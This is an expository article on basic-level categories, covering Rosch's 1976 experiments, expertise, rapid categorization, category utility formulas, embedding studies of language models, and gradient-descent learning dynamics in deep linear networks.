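# Basic-Level Categories in Neural Networks and Human-Like Errors of Generalisation

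## Basic-level categories in human thought

A basic-level category is one at a middle level of generality, such as "dog", "chair" or "car", that people prefer when they name or recognise an ordinary thing. A Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal, but most people who see one say "dog". Psychologists call the broader level ("animal") superordinate and the narrower level ("Dalmatian") subordinate. When people use the middle level faster, more accurately or more often than the other two, psychologists call this a basic-level advantage.

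Dividing categories into superordinate, basic and subordinate levels is a simplification. Lake's lecture slides, *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*, list nine possible names for one cow: object, living thing, animal, mammal, ungulate, bovine, cow, Holstein Friesian and "Betsy". By convention, everything above the basic level is superordinate and everything below it is subordinate. Applying this convention requires first finding the basic level through experiments on how people behave.

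Neural networks learn largely from pictures and text that people have produced, which raises the question of whether they acquire the same middle level. It helps to consider separately which distinctions a network represents first, which names it uses, and where it puts a category's boundary. A network might separate animals from vehicles early in training, still produce the word "dog" at the end of training, and yet draw the boundary of "dog" where no person would. In people, too, one of these does not always predict the others.

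### The experiments of 1976

The classic evidence comes from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which proposed that attributes in the world tend to occur together. For example, creatures with feathers usually have wings, and creatures with fur usually do not. If so, some ways of grouping things capture these patterns better than others. Members of a very broad category have little in common, while members of a very narrow one share nearly all their attributes with members of neighbouring categories. The basic level should then be the broadest level at which members still have a lot in common.

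To test this, the researchers gave 200 students names from nine taxonomies and asked them to list attributes of each thing. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them wrote it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In the corrected lists, "furniture" had no common attributes. Table, lamp and chair averaged 7.0, and narrower kinds such as "kitchen table" and "floor lamp" averaged only 7.8. The pattern was less clear for vehicles, which had 1, 11.7 and 16.8 attributes at the top, middle and bottom levels, but the increase from top to middle was still about twice the increase from middle to bottom.

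Living things gave a surprise. On the strength of anthropologists' work on folk names for plants, the researchers had expected the basic level to lie at "maple", "trout" and "sparrow". The students' lists put it one step higher, at "tree", "fish" and "bird". "Bird" already had 11 attributes before any judge corrected the lists, and kinds such as eagle and sparrow averaged 14.7. ("Animal" was missing from this experiment, because English speakers often use it to mean "mammal".)

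Lists of attributes depend on words, so Rosch and colleagues also measured shape. They traced outlines from photographs, scaled them to the same size, laid one over another and computed the ratio of the shared area to the area not shared. In 15 of 16 basic-level categories, including dogs and cats, outlines overlapped more within the category than across its superordinate. Overlap increased again within subordinate categories, but by much less. The researchers then averaged pairs of outlines. When both came from the same basic-level category, students named the object correctly on about 25 of 32 drawings. They could recognise an average of a chair and a bed, for example, as furniture only if they could still make out one of the two originals.

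The test that shaped later debate measured verification speed. Forty-five students heard a word, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed one of two keys to show whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds on average with a basic-level word, 591 with a superordinate word and 659 with a subordinate one. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise a thing as a member of its basic-level category and work out its other categories afterwards. That conclusion was broader than the design, because the pictures showed only fruit and man-made objects, and every wrong word came from a different superordinate category than the picture. A picture of a chair might follow the name of a fruit but never the word "table", so no student had to distinguish a chair from similar objects.

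Free naming gave the most lopsided result, with 1,595 of the 1,618 names that students wrote under pictures at the basic level. Students wrote basic-level names even when only a subordinate name would have distinguished a picture from the others in their packet. Not knowing the other names does not explain this, because other students from the same population made no errors on superordinate names and few on subordinate names outside trees and fish. Word frequency does not explain it either, since the superordinate word was more common in print in nine of the fifteen available comparisons.

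Rosch and colleagues also proposed a measure, cue validity, that was meant to peak at the basic level. Corter and Gluck (1992) repeat the objection that cue validity, treated as a probability, always favours the broadest category. Category utility and other measures that followed cue validity are meant to avoid this problem.

### Poor examples and blurred edges

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives robins and sparrows as typical birds, and ostriches and penguins as atypical ones. Rosch and Mervis traced this difference to the attributes that items share. A typical member shares many attributes with the rest of its category and few with members of other categories.

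The basic-level advantage can disappear for atypical members of a category. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, describe an experiment by Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell in which people confirmed that a picture showed a penguin faster than they confirmed that it showed a bird. Murphy and Brownell explain this by a category's distinctiveness (how much it differs from competing categories) and its specificity (how much it tells you). "Animal" is distinctive but uninformative, while "robin" is informative but hard to distinguish from other small birds. "Bird" is reasonably distinctive and informative, so people usually confirm it fastest. "Penguin" also has both properties, and a penguin is a poor match for "bird". D'Lauro and colleagues (2008) apply the same account to faces, where people identify a familiar person individually as fast as they classify the face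 as human.

This account treats the basic level as a usual outcome of recognition, with known exceptions. I think the evidence favours it over the view that the basic level is a fixed first stage.

 The later findings on experts point the same way.

Typicality also affects how consistently people judge category membership. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. A network that classifies bookends as furniture has therefore not clearly made a mistake. To show that a network applies a category too broadly, researchers need items on which people agree.

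### Experts

Rosch and colleagues suggested that expertise might move the basic level. One participant in their 1976 experiments, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for particular kinds of airplane than the other students did. He also pictured airplanes from underneath, with their engines, while others pictured the top or the side. Tanaka and Taylor tested the idea with dog experts and birdwatchers who had at least ten years' experience.

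In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new attributes for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog". Outside it, they showed the ordinary pattern of listing most new attributes at the basic level. They also gave subordinate names to 57% of pictures from their own field and 21% from the other. Within their own field, the rate was 74% for birdwatchers and 40% for dog experts. Tanaka and Taylor plausibly suggest that the groups differed because birdwatching largely consists of identifying species quickly, whereas a dog expert often breeds or trains only one or two breeds.

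The verification times, in milliseconds for correct matches, were as follows.

| Group and pictures | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

Expertise sped up subordinate decisions until they were about as fast as basic-level ones, but not clearly faster. Tanaka and Taylor therefore resist the claim that the basic level moves down. "Dog" remains the broadest category whose members share a shape, for experts and novices alike, but experts use the level below more readily. Whether this counts as a shift depends on whether the basic level is defined by the structure of the objects or by people's preferences. For novices, both definitions pick out the same level, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

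### Very brief displays

A more serious challenge came from experiments that required people to respond quickly. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds each. Participants lifted a finger from a button as fast as they could, within one second, if the scene contained a target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others it was only a bird (for one group of 18 people) or only a dog (for another 18). Across participants, both kinds of block used the same bird and dog photographs, so easier pictures cannot explain a difference in performance between them.

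People took 394 milliseconds on average to respond to animals and 434 to respond to birds. In the dog experiment, they took 386 milliseconds to respond to animals and 452 to respond to dogs. Rosch and colleagues found the opposite order. Other animals caused 90% of the false alarms in the bird task and 95% in the dog task. People looking for dogs responded wrongly to 38.5% of bears, while people looking for birds responded wrongly to only 6% of them.

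A second experiment varied how many of the non-target pictures showed other animals. People took 459 milliseconds to respond to a dog when half of them did, 478 when all did, and 391 when none did. The last figure is nearly the same as the 395 milliseconds for "animal". The delay therefore comes from having to separate dogs from things that resemble them, not from the category "dog" itself. Macé and colleagues take this as evidence that coarse information, enough for "animal", becomes available before the finer information that "dog" requires. Coarse information is also enough for the dog task when there are no other animals to reject.

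Praß, Grimsen and colleagues (2013), in *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization*, found the same overall order with a different task, in which people chose between two categories after a 30-millisecond display. Superordinate choices (animal or vehicle) were fastest and subordinate ones slowest, but the size of the gap depended on the objects. Against a plain grey background, people took 60 milliseconds longer to choose between dog and cat than to classify the same kinds of picture as animals, but only 10 milliseconds longer to choose between car and bus than to classify vehicles.

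The pictures themselves may be part of the explanation. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, showed people images for 12.5 milliseconds after filtering out either the coarse or the fine detail. Coarse detail was enough to tell an animal from a non-animal, but telling birds from other animals, or ducks from pigeons, depended more on fine detail. Two computer models showed a similar pattern of accuracy, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the information in the images. However, the non-animal in these tests was always a car, which made the broad distinction very easy.

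Easy alternatives cannot fully explain the basic-level advantage found in 1976, because Macé and colleagues also used easy alternatives and found no advantage for either "dog" or "animal". They suggest that words make the difference. Students in the 1976 experiment had to take in a new word on every trial, while the people watching flashed scenes looked for one target through a whole block. Macé and colleagues connect this with a theory from James McClelland, Timothy Rogers and Karalyn Patterson, in which an object's representation develops from coarse to fine. The word "animal" begins to become active first, but "bird" catches up quickly because birds are so similar to one another. On this account, fast responses without words favour the broad category, and slower responses that involve words favour the basic level.

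Ashtiani and colleagues note that Michael Mack and Thomas Palmeri have questioned whether rapid displays can reveal the order of processing, and cite work in which the superordinate advantage persisted at exposures from 25 to 500 milliseconds. If that result holds, display time matters less than the pressure to respond quickly and the absence of words.

### What children learn first

Research on children contains a similar conflict. Rosch and colleagues went through weekly two-hour recordings of one girl, Sarah, in the earliest stage of her speech, and found that practically all her nouns in the nine taxonomies were basic-level names. When thirty three-year-olds named pictures, 269 of their 270 answers were at the basic level. Some were wrong, as when children called grapes "blueberries", but they were wrong at the right level. (Young children also stretch words to things outside the category,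 which is a separate matter from the level of the word.)

Yet Macé and colleagues cite work by Jean Mandler in which children of 18 to 30 months had broad categories of animals and vehicles but did not clearly distinguish the basic-level categories within them. Rosch and colleagues themselves mention a memory experiment in which two-year-olds showed some grasp of superordinate categories.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tasks. In one of the 1976 experiments, three-year-olds saw three pictures and picked the two that were "the same kind of thing". They were right 99% of the time when the matching pair shared a basic-level category, and 55% of the time when it shared only a superordinate category. But the third picture always came from a different superordinate category, so a child shown two cats and a car could pair the cats without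 being able to tell a cat from a dog. Mandler's younger children did poorly on a task much closer to telling cats from dogs. A child can find two cats more alike than a cat and a dog, and learn the word "cat" early, while still being unsure where the line between cats and dogs falls.

First words also depend on what adults say. Rosch and colleagues grant that adults may mostly use basic-level names with children, and count this in favour of their theory. If they do, a child's vocabulary is weak evidence about which distinctions the child drew first. Tanaka and Taylor cite a study of Tzeltal Mayan children, in a farming society in Mexico, who learned narrower plant names before more inclusive ones.

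Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from treating naming, recognising and telling apart as one ability. Naming shows which word a person chooses when several would be true. Recognition tests measure how fast someone can match a thing to a category the experimenter has supplied. Telling two things apart requires only that a person respond to them differently, with or without a word for either. Tanaka and Taylor's experts show how much naming and telling apart can differ. Outside their own field, they used subordinate names for only 21% of pictures, although they could supply those names for nearly all of them when asked afterwards.

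### What it means for a network to have a category

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand labels. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from a target, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over a great many examples, and the network can learn to recognise dogs without being given a definition of a dog. The target may be a person's label for a picture, the next word of a text, or a match between a picture and its caption.

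Most networks do this work in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's embedding, and an encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns inputs into embeddings. Researchers can treat an embedding as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and measure the distance between two points. After a network is trained on photographs, its embeddings of two dog pictures are often closer together than its embeddings of a dog picture and a truck picture, even if the pixels of the two dog pictures have little in common.

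One model in the study by Ashtiani and colleagues is a simple example of this arrangement, although its features did not come from the kind of training just described. The model compares a photograph with thousands of small patches from other images and records how well each patch matches as a long list of numbers. A separate step then finds the training picture with the most similar list and gives the new photograph the same label. The list serves as an embedding, and the category depends on both the list and the rule used to choose a label from it.

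A researcher who says that a network has the category "dog" might mean several things. The network may output "dog" for dogs and for little else, which corresponds to naming in people. Or its embeddings of dogs may lie close together and away from those of cats, so that a simple classifier can separate them, which is closer to people's ability to tell the two apart. Reaction time has no obvious counterpart, since an ordinary image classifier performs the same amount of computation for every picture. Researchers can instead measure how early in training a distinction appears, or in which layer, but when it appears in training is more like a child's development than an adult's speed of response.

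A single embedding can also carry all three levels, so separate classifiers might detect "animal", "dog" and "Dalmatian" from it, all with high accuracy. To show that a network has a basic level, the middle level must therefore stand out in some measurable way, beyond being detectable. For example, dogs might form a more compact and better separated group than animals or Dalmatians do, or the network might produce the word "dog" when "animal" and "Dalmatian" would be equally correct.

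## Formulas for finding the basic level

Murphy and Brownell propose that the basic level is the best balance between informativeness and distinctiveness. If they are right, it should be possible to calculate the basic level, and psychologists have looked for a formula that does so from a list of things and their features. Such a formula would be useful for studying neural networks because it doesn't require reaction times.

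A small invented taxonomy of animals and vehicles makes the proposals easy to compare. Animals are dogs or birds, vehicles are cars or boats, and each of these four categories has two kinds, such as Dalmatians and beagles for dogs. All eight kinds are equally common. Each superordinate category has one feature of its own, each basic category has four, and each subordinate kind has one, which makes 26 features in total. A Dalmatian has six of them: one that all animals share, four that all dogs share, and one that only Dalmatians have.

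### Cue validity and category validity

Rosch and colleagues proposed cue validity, the probability P(c|f) that a thing belongs to category c given that it has feature f. In the invented taxonomy, a thing with one of the dog features is certain to be both a dog and an animal, while a thing with the animal feature is certain to be an animal but has only an even chance of being a dog. Because every dog is an animal, no feature can make "dog" more probable than "animal". The same holds in any strict hierarchy, so cue validity never ranks a category above the broader one that contains it.

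Category validity is the reverse probability, P(f|c), that a thing has the feature given that it belongs to the category. It tends to be highest at the narrowest level. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, give the example that a robin is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general, because "bird" includes penguins.

Since one score favours the top level and the other favours the bottom, an obvious remedy is to multiply them. G. V. Jones proposed this in 1983 and called the product collocation. Summed over all features in the invented taxonomy, it comes to 6 for a superordinate category, 5.5 for a basic one and 3.25 for a subordinate one, so the superordinate category still scores highest. Corter and Gluck found a similar result with real data. They computed the sum for nine basic-level categories from the 1976 attribute lists, and in seven cases the superordinate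 category scored higher than the basic one.

### Category utility

Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, began with what categories are for. On their account, a category is useful to the extent that knowing it helps a person guess a thing's features. They called the resulting score category utility:

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the share of all things that belong to the category, P(f) is the share of all things that have the feature, and the sum runs over features.

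The squares come from assuming that people match their guesses to the frequencies they have seen, as they tend to do in experiments on probability learning. In Corter and Gluck's newspaper example, if 60% of newspapers have a picture on the front, a person guesses "picture" 60% of the time and correctly guesses "picture" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases. Among tabloids, 90% have a picture, so the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for someone who knows that the paper is a tabloid. A third of newspapers are tabloids, which gives "tabloid" a category utility of about 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36) = 0.15. Black ink adds nothing to the score because all newspapers have it.

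The formula counts only correct guesses that a feature is present. In the invented taxonomy this makes no difference to the ranking, because every kind has six features and counting correct guesses of absence as well would simply double every score. The sum does have to cover all 26 features, including the 19 that no dog has. (Corter and Gluck describe it as a sum over the features of the category's own members, but their published score for kinds of fruit comes out only if absent features count too.)

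For "dog", the animal feature and the four dog features are certain, so they contribute 5. Each of the two breed features occurs in half of all dogs and contributes 0.25, which brings the total to 5.5. The same sum for the whole population, ignoring category, is 1.625. Dogs are a quarter of the population, so the category utility of "dog" is (5.5 − 1.625) / 4, or about 0.97.

| Level | P(c) | Σ P(f\|c)² | Gain over 1.625 | Category utility |
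|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate ("animal") | 1/2 | 3.25 | 1.625 | 0.81 |
| Basic ("dog") | 1/4 | 5.50 | 3.875 | 0.97 |
| Subordinate ("Dalmatian") | 1/8 | 6.00 | 4.375 | 0.55 |

Each step down halves P(c). Moving from "animal" to "dog" more than doubles the gain in predictability, which outweighs the halving, but moving from "dog" to "Dalmatian" adds very little to that gain.

### How well category utility matches people

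Corter and Gluck applied the formula to three of the 1976 hierarchies: fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic-level categories scored higher than both their superordinate and their subordinates. For fruit, the averages were 1.13 at the basic level and 0.69 at the subordinate level. But the superordinates could only score zero, because each hierarchy was treated as the whole population. If every item is a fruit, learning that an item is a fruit adds no information.

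They therefore added to each hierarchy an invented rival superordinate that shared no features with the original. Only five of the nine basic-level categories then ranked first, and "fruit" ranked above apple, peach and grapes. A complete lack of overlap is unrealistic, since other foods are also sweet. When the rival shared two features with fruit, apple and peach ranked first again. The result depends heavily on the population, and nobody has a principled list of everything a person might compare with an apple.

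Another weakness of the attribute lists is that people wrote them in response to words, and may have written more for "apple" because they use that word most. If so, the lists would partly reflect the preference they are supposed to explain.

Experiments with invented categories avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides which features go together and every name is new. Gregory Murphy and E. E. Smith taught people a taxonomy of 16 drawings of fictitious tools. People later confirmed the middle-level names fastest, in 678 milliseconds, against 723 for the narrow names and 879 for the broad ones. Category utility is also highest at the middle level, at 0.47. But its scores for the other two levels are almost the same (0.30 and 0.31), so it doesn't predict that people would be much slower with the broad names than with the narrow ones.

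Hoffmann and Ziessler built three taxonomies from schematic drawings, arranging the features so that a different level should be basic in each. People were fastest at the top level in one taxonomy, the middle in another and the bottom in the third. Category utility predicted the fastest level in two of the taxonomies and tied the top and middle levels in the other. I find this the best evidence for the formula, because it follows people's preference even when they prefer a level other than the middle one.

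Gluck and Corter also defined a version that includes what a person learns from hearing that a thing is *not* in the category. This version ordered the reaction times correctly in all three of Hoffmann and Ziessler's taxonomies. But Corter and Gluck (1985) report in *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization* that it rated the middle and top levels of the fictitious tools equally. In the eight-kind taxonomy it gives 1.63, 1.29 and 0.63 from top to bottom, so "animal" scores higher than "dog". The basic level scores highest there only if we ignore what a person learns from hearing "not a dog".

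### What the formula implies for experts

Dog experts and birdwatchers recognise subordinate kinds about as fast as basic-level ones. An expert knows more about each breed, which raises the question of how many extra features a breed would need before its category utility exceeded that of "dog".

If each of the eight kinds has k features of its own instead of one, a basic category scores 0.875 + 6k/64 and a subordinate category scores 0.4375 + 7k/64. The subordinate score grows only slightly faster, because a feature of Dalmatians also raises the score of "dog". A subordinate category scores higher only when each kind has more than 28 features of its own, seven times the number that separate dogs from birds. With four features per kind, "dog" scores 1.25 and "Dalmatian" about 0.88. Tanaka and Taylor's experts listed nearly as many new attributes for "beagle" as for "dog", so by this calculation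 "dog" should still have scored much higher.

The result changes with the population, and Gluck and Corter present this dependence on context as an advantage of their measure. If the population contains only animals, the threshold drops from 28 features to 8. If it contains only dogs, "dog" has a score of zero and a single breed feature is enough. A breeder is in roughly that position at a dog show, but not when shopping for furniture.

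Attention could have a similar effect. Corter and Gluck acknowledge that some features are more noticeable than others and suggest that weights could represent this. If four breed features had seven times the weight of the rest, the levels would tie.

The formula assumes that a person can always tell whether a thing is in the category, so better recognition cannot raise a word's value above the formula's result. A novice who often fails to recognise a beagle gets less than 0.55 from the word, and an expert who never fails gets 0.55. Gosselin and Schyns (2000), in *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance*, propose a rival model that includes recognition directly. In it, performance depends on how many features a person must check to place a thing in a category and how easy those checks are. Practice could plausibly make the checks for a breed easier without any change in the dogs themselves.

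So category utility can account for experts, but only with a suitable population or suitable weights, and choosing these after seeing the reaction times would make the theory very hard to refute. For a neural network, at least, the training data is a natural choice of population. A network trained mostly on dogs should then favour breeds more than one trained on a wide mixture of things.

### Predicting the basic level in WordNet

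Category utility needs a list of features for every category, and such lists rarely exist outside psychology experiments. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, tried to do without them. They used WordNet, a large database that arranges English words by meaning, and took all 518 concepts under hand tools, edible fruit and musical instruments. Two of the researchers labelled each concept as basic-level or not. They agreed on 453, which gives a kappa of 0.73. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

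The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the concepts they agreed on. Its inputs included a concept's depth in the hierarchy, the length of its definition, the length of its shortest name, the number of meanings of its most ambiguous name, and the frequency of its most common name in Google's scanned books. Across all three domains, the most useful inputs were depth, frequency and definition length, in that order.

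This worked well within one domain. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on basic and non-basic concepts, was 0.95 for fruit and 0.84 for musical instruments, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A single model for all three domains also reached 0.84. The classifier performed much worse on a domain it had not been trained on.

| New domain | Balanced accuracy, raw inputs | Structural inputs rescaled | Word inputs rescaled |
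|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Fruit | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Musical instruments | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Rescaling means dividing each value by its average in the domain. It helps because WordNet's editors treated domains differently. For example, definitions of instruments are 20% longer, and 65% of the fruit concepts have a link to a part or a whole, compared with 10% and 17% in the other domains. Rescaling needs no new labels, but it requires deciding what counts as a domain.

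The two annotators disagreed about 65 concepts. One thought "berry" was basic-level, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry". They also disagreed about raisins, prunes and dried apricots. On these 65 concepts the classifier was little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12 against one annotator's labels and less against the other's. Hollink and colleagues suggest that some concepts may have no clear basic level, and the annotators would have liked the option of saying so.

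These scores measure agreement with two people's opinions about where the basic level lies. Hollink and colleagues did not measure naming or reaction times. A good prediction from word frequency also does not explain the basic level by itself, since people may use a word often because it names a basic-level category. Corter and Gluck likewise treat short and frequent names as effects of a category's usefulness. The direction of cause matters less in practice, and an online shop could use such a classifier to decide whether to call a product an apple or a Granny Smith.

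### Compression and meaning in language models

Replacing the squared probabilities in category utility with probabilities times their logarithms gives a score in bits, the unit information theory uses to measure reductions in uncertainty. Corter and Gluck found that the two versions rank categories almost identically. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score to build a hierarchy. Its program places examples one at a time, creating, merging or splitting categories to maximise the information that categories carry about features. In a simulation of an experiment about members of two fictional clubs, the program, like people, classified the most typical members best even though it had never seen them. The paper tests typicality and classification, but not whether people would prefer the middle of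 the resulting hierarchy.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) apply related ideas to large language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories and human ratings of how typical each item is. They compared these with embeddings from more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters, including BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The method needs access to the embeddings, so they used only models with publicly available weights, and the results do not cover closed commercial systems.

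The researchers used k-means to group the items in each model's embedding space into compact clusters, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the agreement between the clusters and the categories with adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

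Shani and colleagues also give an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for words before it processes any context. Their detailed results do not seem to support this figure. No model listed scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.03 or less on each. The list omits the older word-embedding methods Word2Vec and GloVe. The best-layer figures may be sound, but choosing the best layer using the same data that supplies the score tends to inflate every model's score.

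Typicality gave weaker results. If a model's embeddings reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.15 for most Llama-type models, which learn to predict the next word. It reached 0.38 for BERT on the smallest dataset, and between 0.35 and 0.44 for Word2Vec. Layers that separated the categories best usually did worse on typicality. This shows that the distance between two word vectors is a poor guide to typicality. It doesn't show that the models lack the information, because a model might still rank birds sensibly if asked.

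The boldest claim is that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. It depends on this measure:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster)

I(X;C) is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. It is zero when all items share one cluster and largest when each has its own. The distance term measures how spread out the items are within their clusters, and β, set to 1 in the main comparison, is its weight. A lower L means a better trade-off between the two terms. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that people give up statistical efficiency for richer and more flexible concepts.

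I do not think the comparison supports this. K-means reduces the squared distances between items and their cluster centres, and L then scores the result using the same distances in the same embedding space. People formed their categories without access to that space, so these categories would probably score worse even if people were excellent compressors by their own standards. Clusters from one language model would be at a similar disadvantage in the embedding space of another. A fairer test would score both sets of categories in a space that neither had been fitted to, such as one built from features listed by a separate group of people.

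The measure could in principle help identify the basic level. Suppose each kind in the eight-kind taxonomy is represented by 26 numbers, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. With β = 1, L is 3.75 for the two superordinate categories, 2.5 for the four basic ones and 3 for the eight separate kinds. The basic level has the lowest L for much the same reason that it has the highest category utility. Four categories remove most of the spread, and using eight adds another bit while removing little more. But this result holds only when β is between about 0.44 and 2. Doubling all the numbers in the embedding quadruples the squared distances, and at β = 1 the eight separate kinds then have the lowest L, although the taxonomy has not changed. Anyone who used L to find a network's basic level would first have to justify a scale for the embedding.

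Shani and colleagues did not run this kind of test. Their human categories are not nested, so "chair" is an item within "furniture" and never a category containing kinds of chair. Many of the categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing, are superordinate in the terms of the 1976 experiments, while "bird" is basic. The agreement scores therefore measure whether a model groups chairs with tables and apart from apples, but not whether "chair" has any special status between "furniture" and "kitchen chair". The same limit applies to their analysis of one model, OLMo-7B, at 57 points during training. Agreement with human categories rose quickly and then levelled off, but with only one level per category, we cannot tell from the curve which level emerged first.

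Hollink and colleagues had suggested a more direct test for embeddings. They expected the vector for a basic-level concept to be closer to the vectors of its subordinates than to those of its superordinate or siblings, so "apple" would be nearer to "Granny Smith" than to "fruit" or "pear". They left this as a hypothesis, partly because testing it requires embeddings that distinguish a word's meanings.

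## Why gradient descent separates broad categories first

Small neural networks that learn facts about living things separate the broadest groups first and divide them later, a pattern known as progressive differentiation. They learn "animal" before "dog", although "dog" has higher category utility than "animal" or "Dalmatian" and so might be expected to come first. This pattern comes from gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by making small changes to its weights.

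### A network that learns about plants and animals

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, trained a network on eight living things: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. The network received an item and a type of question, such as "canary" and "can", and had to switch on the right answers, such as "move", "fly" and "sing". They paused training at intervals to record the network's internal pattern for each item.

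After 50 passes through the training data, the eight patterns were almost the same. After 100, plants had separated from animals, but the network did not yet distinguish trees from flowers, and its pattern for the oak was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By 150 passes, trees had separated from flowers and birds from fish.

This order depends on which properties occur together, not just on how often each one occurs. Three of the eight items are yellow and only two have wings, yet the network learned that a canary has wings well before it learned that a canary is yellow. The items with wings also have feathers and can fly, whereas the yellow items have little else in common. Rogers and McClelland call this tendency of properties to occur together coherent covariation.

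At the start of training, the network has nearly the same internal pattern for all the animals, so a weight change that helps it answer "move" for the canary helps equally for the robin and the salmon. A change that helps it answer "fly" for the canary makes its answer for the salmon worse, and the next salmon example reverses that change. The early layers also receive little useful error signal until the later layers can use a difference between two items. The internal patterns for birds and fish therefore stay similar until the network has largely learned what distinguishes animals from plants.

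### The deep linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, turned this explanation into mathematics by studying a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each feature. If x is the input, the network's prediction is

ŷ = W² W¹ x

where W¹ and W² are the two tables of weights (the 2 is a label, not a power). The network is linear because its units only add up weighted inputs. Ordinary networks also pass each sum through a curve or a threshold. A linear network with a single table of weights could compute everything that this one can, so the second layer adds no ability. It does change the order of learning.

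If each training step is small, the network processes many examples before its weights change much. Learning then depends on averages over the whole training set, particularly how strongly each item is associated with each feature. For the taxonomy of animals and vehicles, this information fits in a table with a row for each of the 26 features, a column for each of the eight kinds, and a 1 wherever a kind has a feature.

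Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the pattern of features that accompanies it. For example, one mode contrasts animals with vehicles, and its feature pattern is positive for the features animals have and negative for those vehicles have. A mode's singular value, s, measures its strength and is large when many items differ along the contrast and many features differ with them.

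In a regular tree, the singular values can be found by counting shared features. A Dalmatian shares all six of its features with itself, five with a beagle, one with each kind of bird, and none with any vehicle. To get the square of s for a contrast, Saxe and colleagues add up one item's similarities to every member of its own category, including itself, and subtract its similarities to the members of a sibling category.

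| Contrast | Calculation of s² | s | Learning time, two layers | Learning time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | (6 + 5 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 13 | 3.61 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Dogs and birds | (6 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 9 | 3 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Dalmatians and beagles | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Cars and boats give the same values as dogs and birds, and the other pairs of kinds give the same values as Dalmatians and beagles. Another mode, also with s² = 13, treats all eight kinds alike. A network that has learned only this mode does not separate any of the kinds, because it predicts the average features of the whole taxonomy for every input.

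### How fast each contrast grows

The learning times in the table come from an equation for a, the strength that a contrast has reached in the network at time t. A contrast has to pass through both layers, so a is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other one. When both are tiny, both change very slowly, but each increase speeds up the next. Starting from small, roughly equal weights, the strength obeys

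τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time and depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor a makes early growth exponential, and the factor (s − a) stops the growth when the contrast reaches its full strength s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the starting strength. A contrast that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its full strength after

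t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The logarithm varies slowly, so the 1/s factor in front of it determines the order. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network learns the superordinate contrast at about t = 1.6, the basic ones at 1.9 and the subordinate ones at 4.6. At t = 0.9, the three types of contrast have reached 65%, 43% and 6% of their full strength.

A network with one layer of weights does not learn broad categories first. Its equation is τ db/dt = s − b, so its growth rate is not multiplied by the strength b already reached. The time to come within ε of full strength s is t ≈ τ ln(s/ε). By this measure, the subordinate contrasts finish slightly first because they have less far to go. As a share of full strength, all three types of contrast grow at the same rate when they start at zero, and all are half learned at t = 0.69. In this theory, progressive differentiation therefore needs both hierarchically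 structured data and a network with at least two layers of weights.

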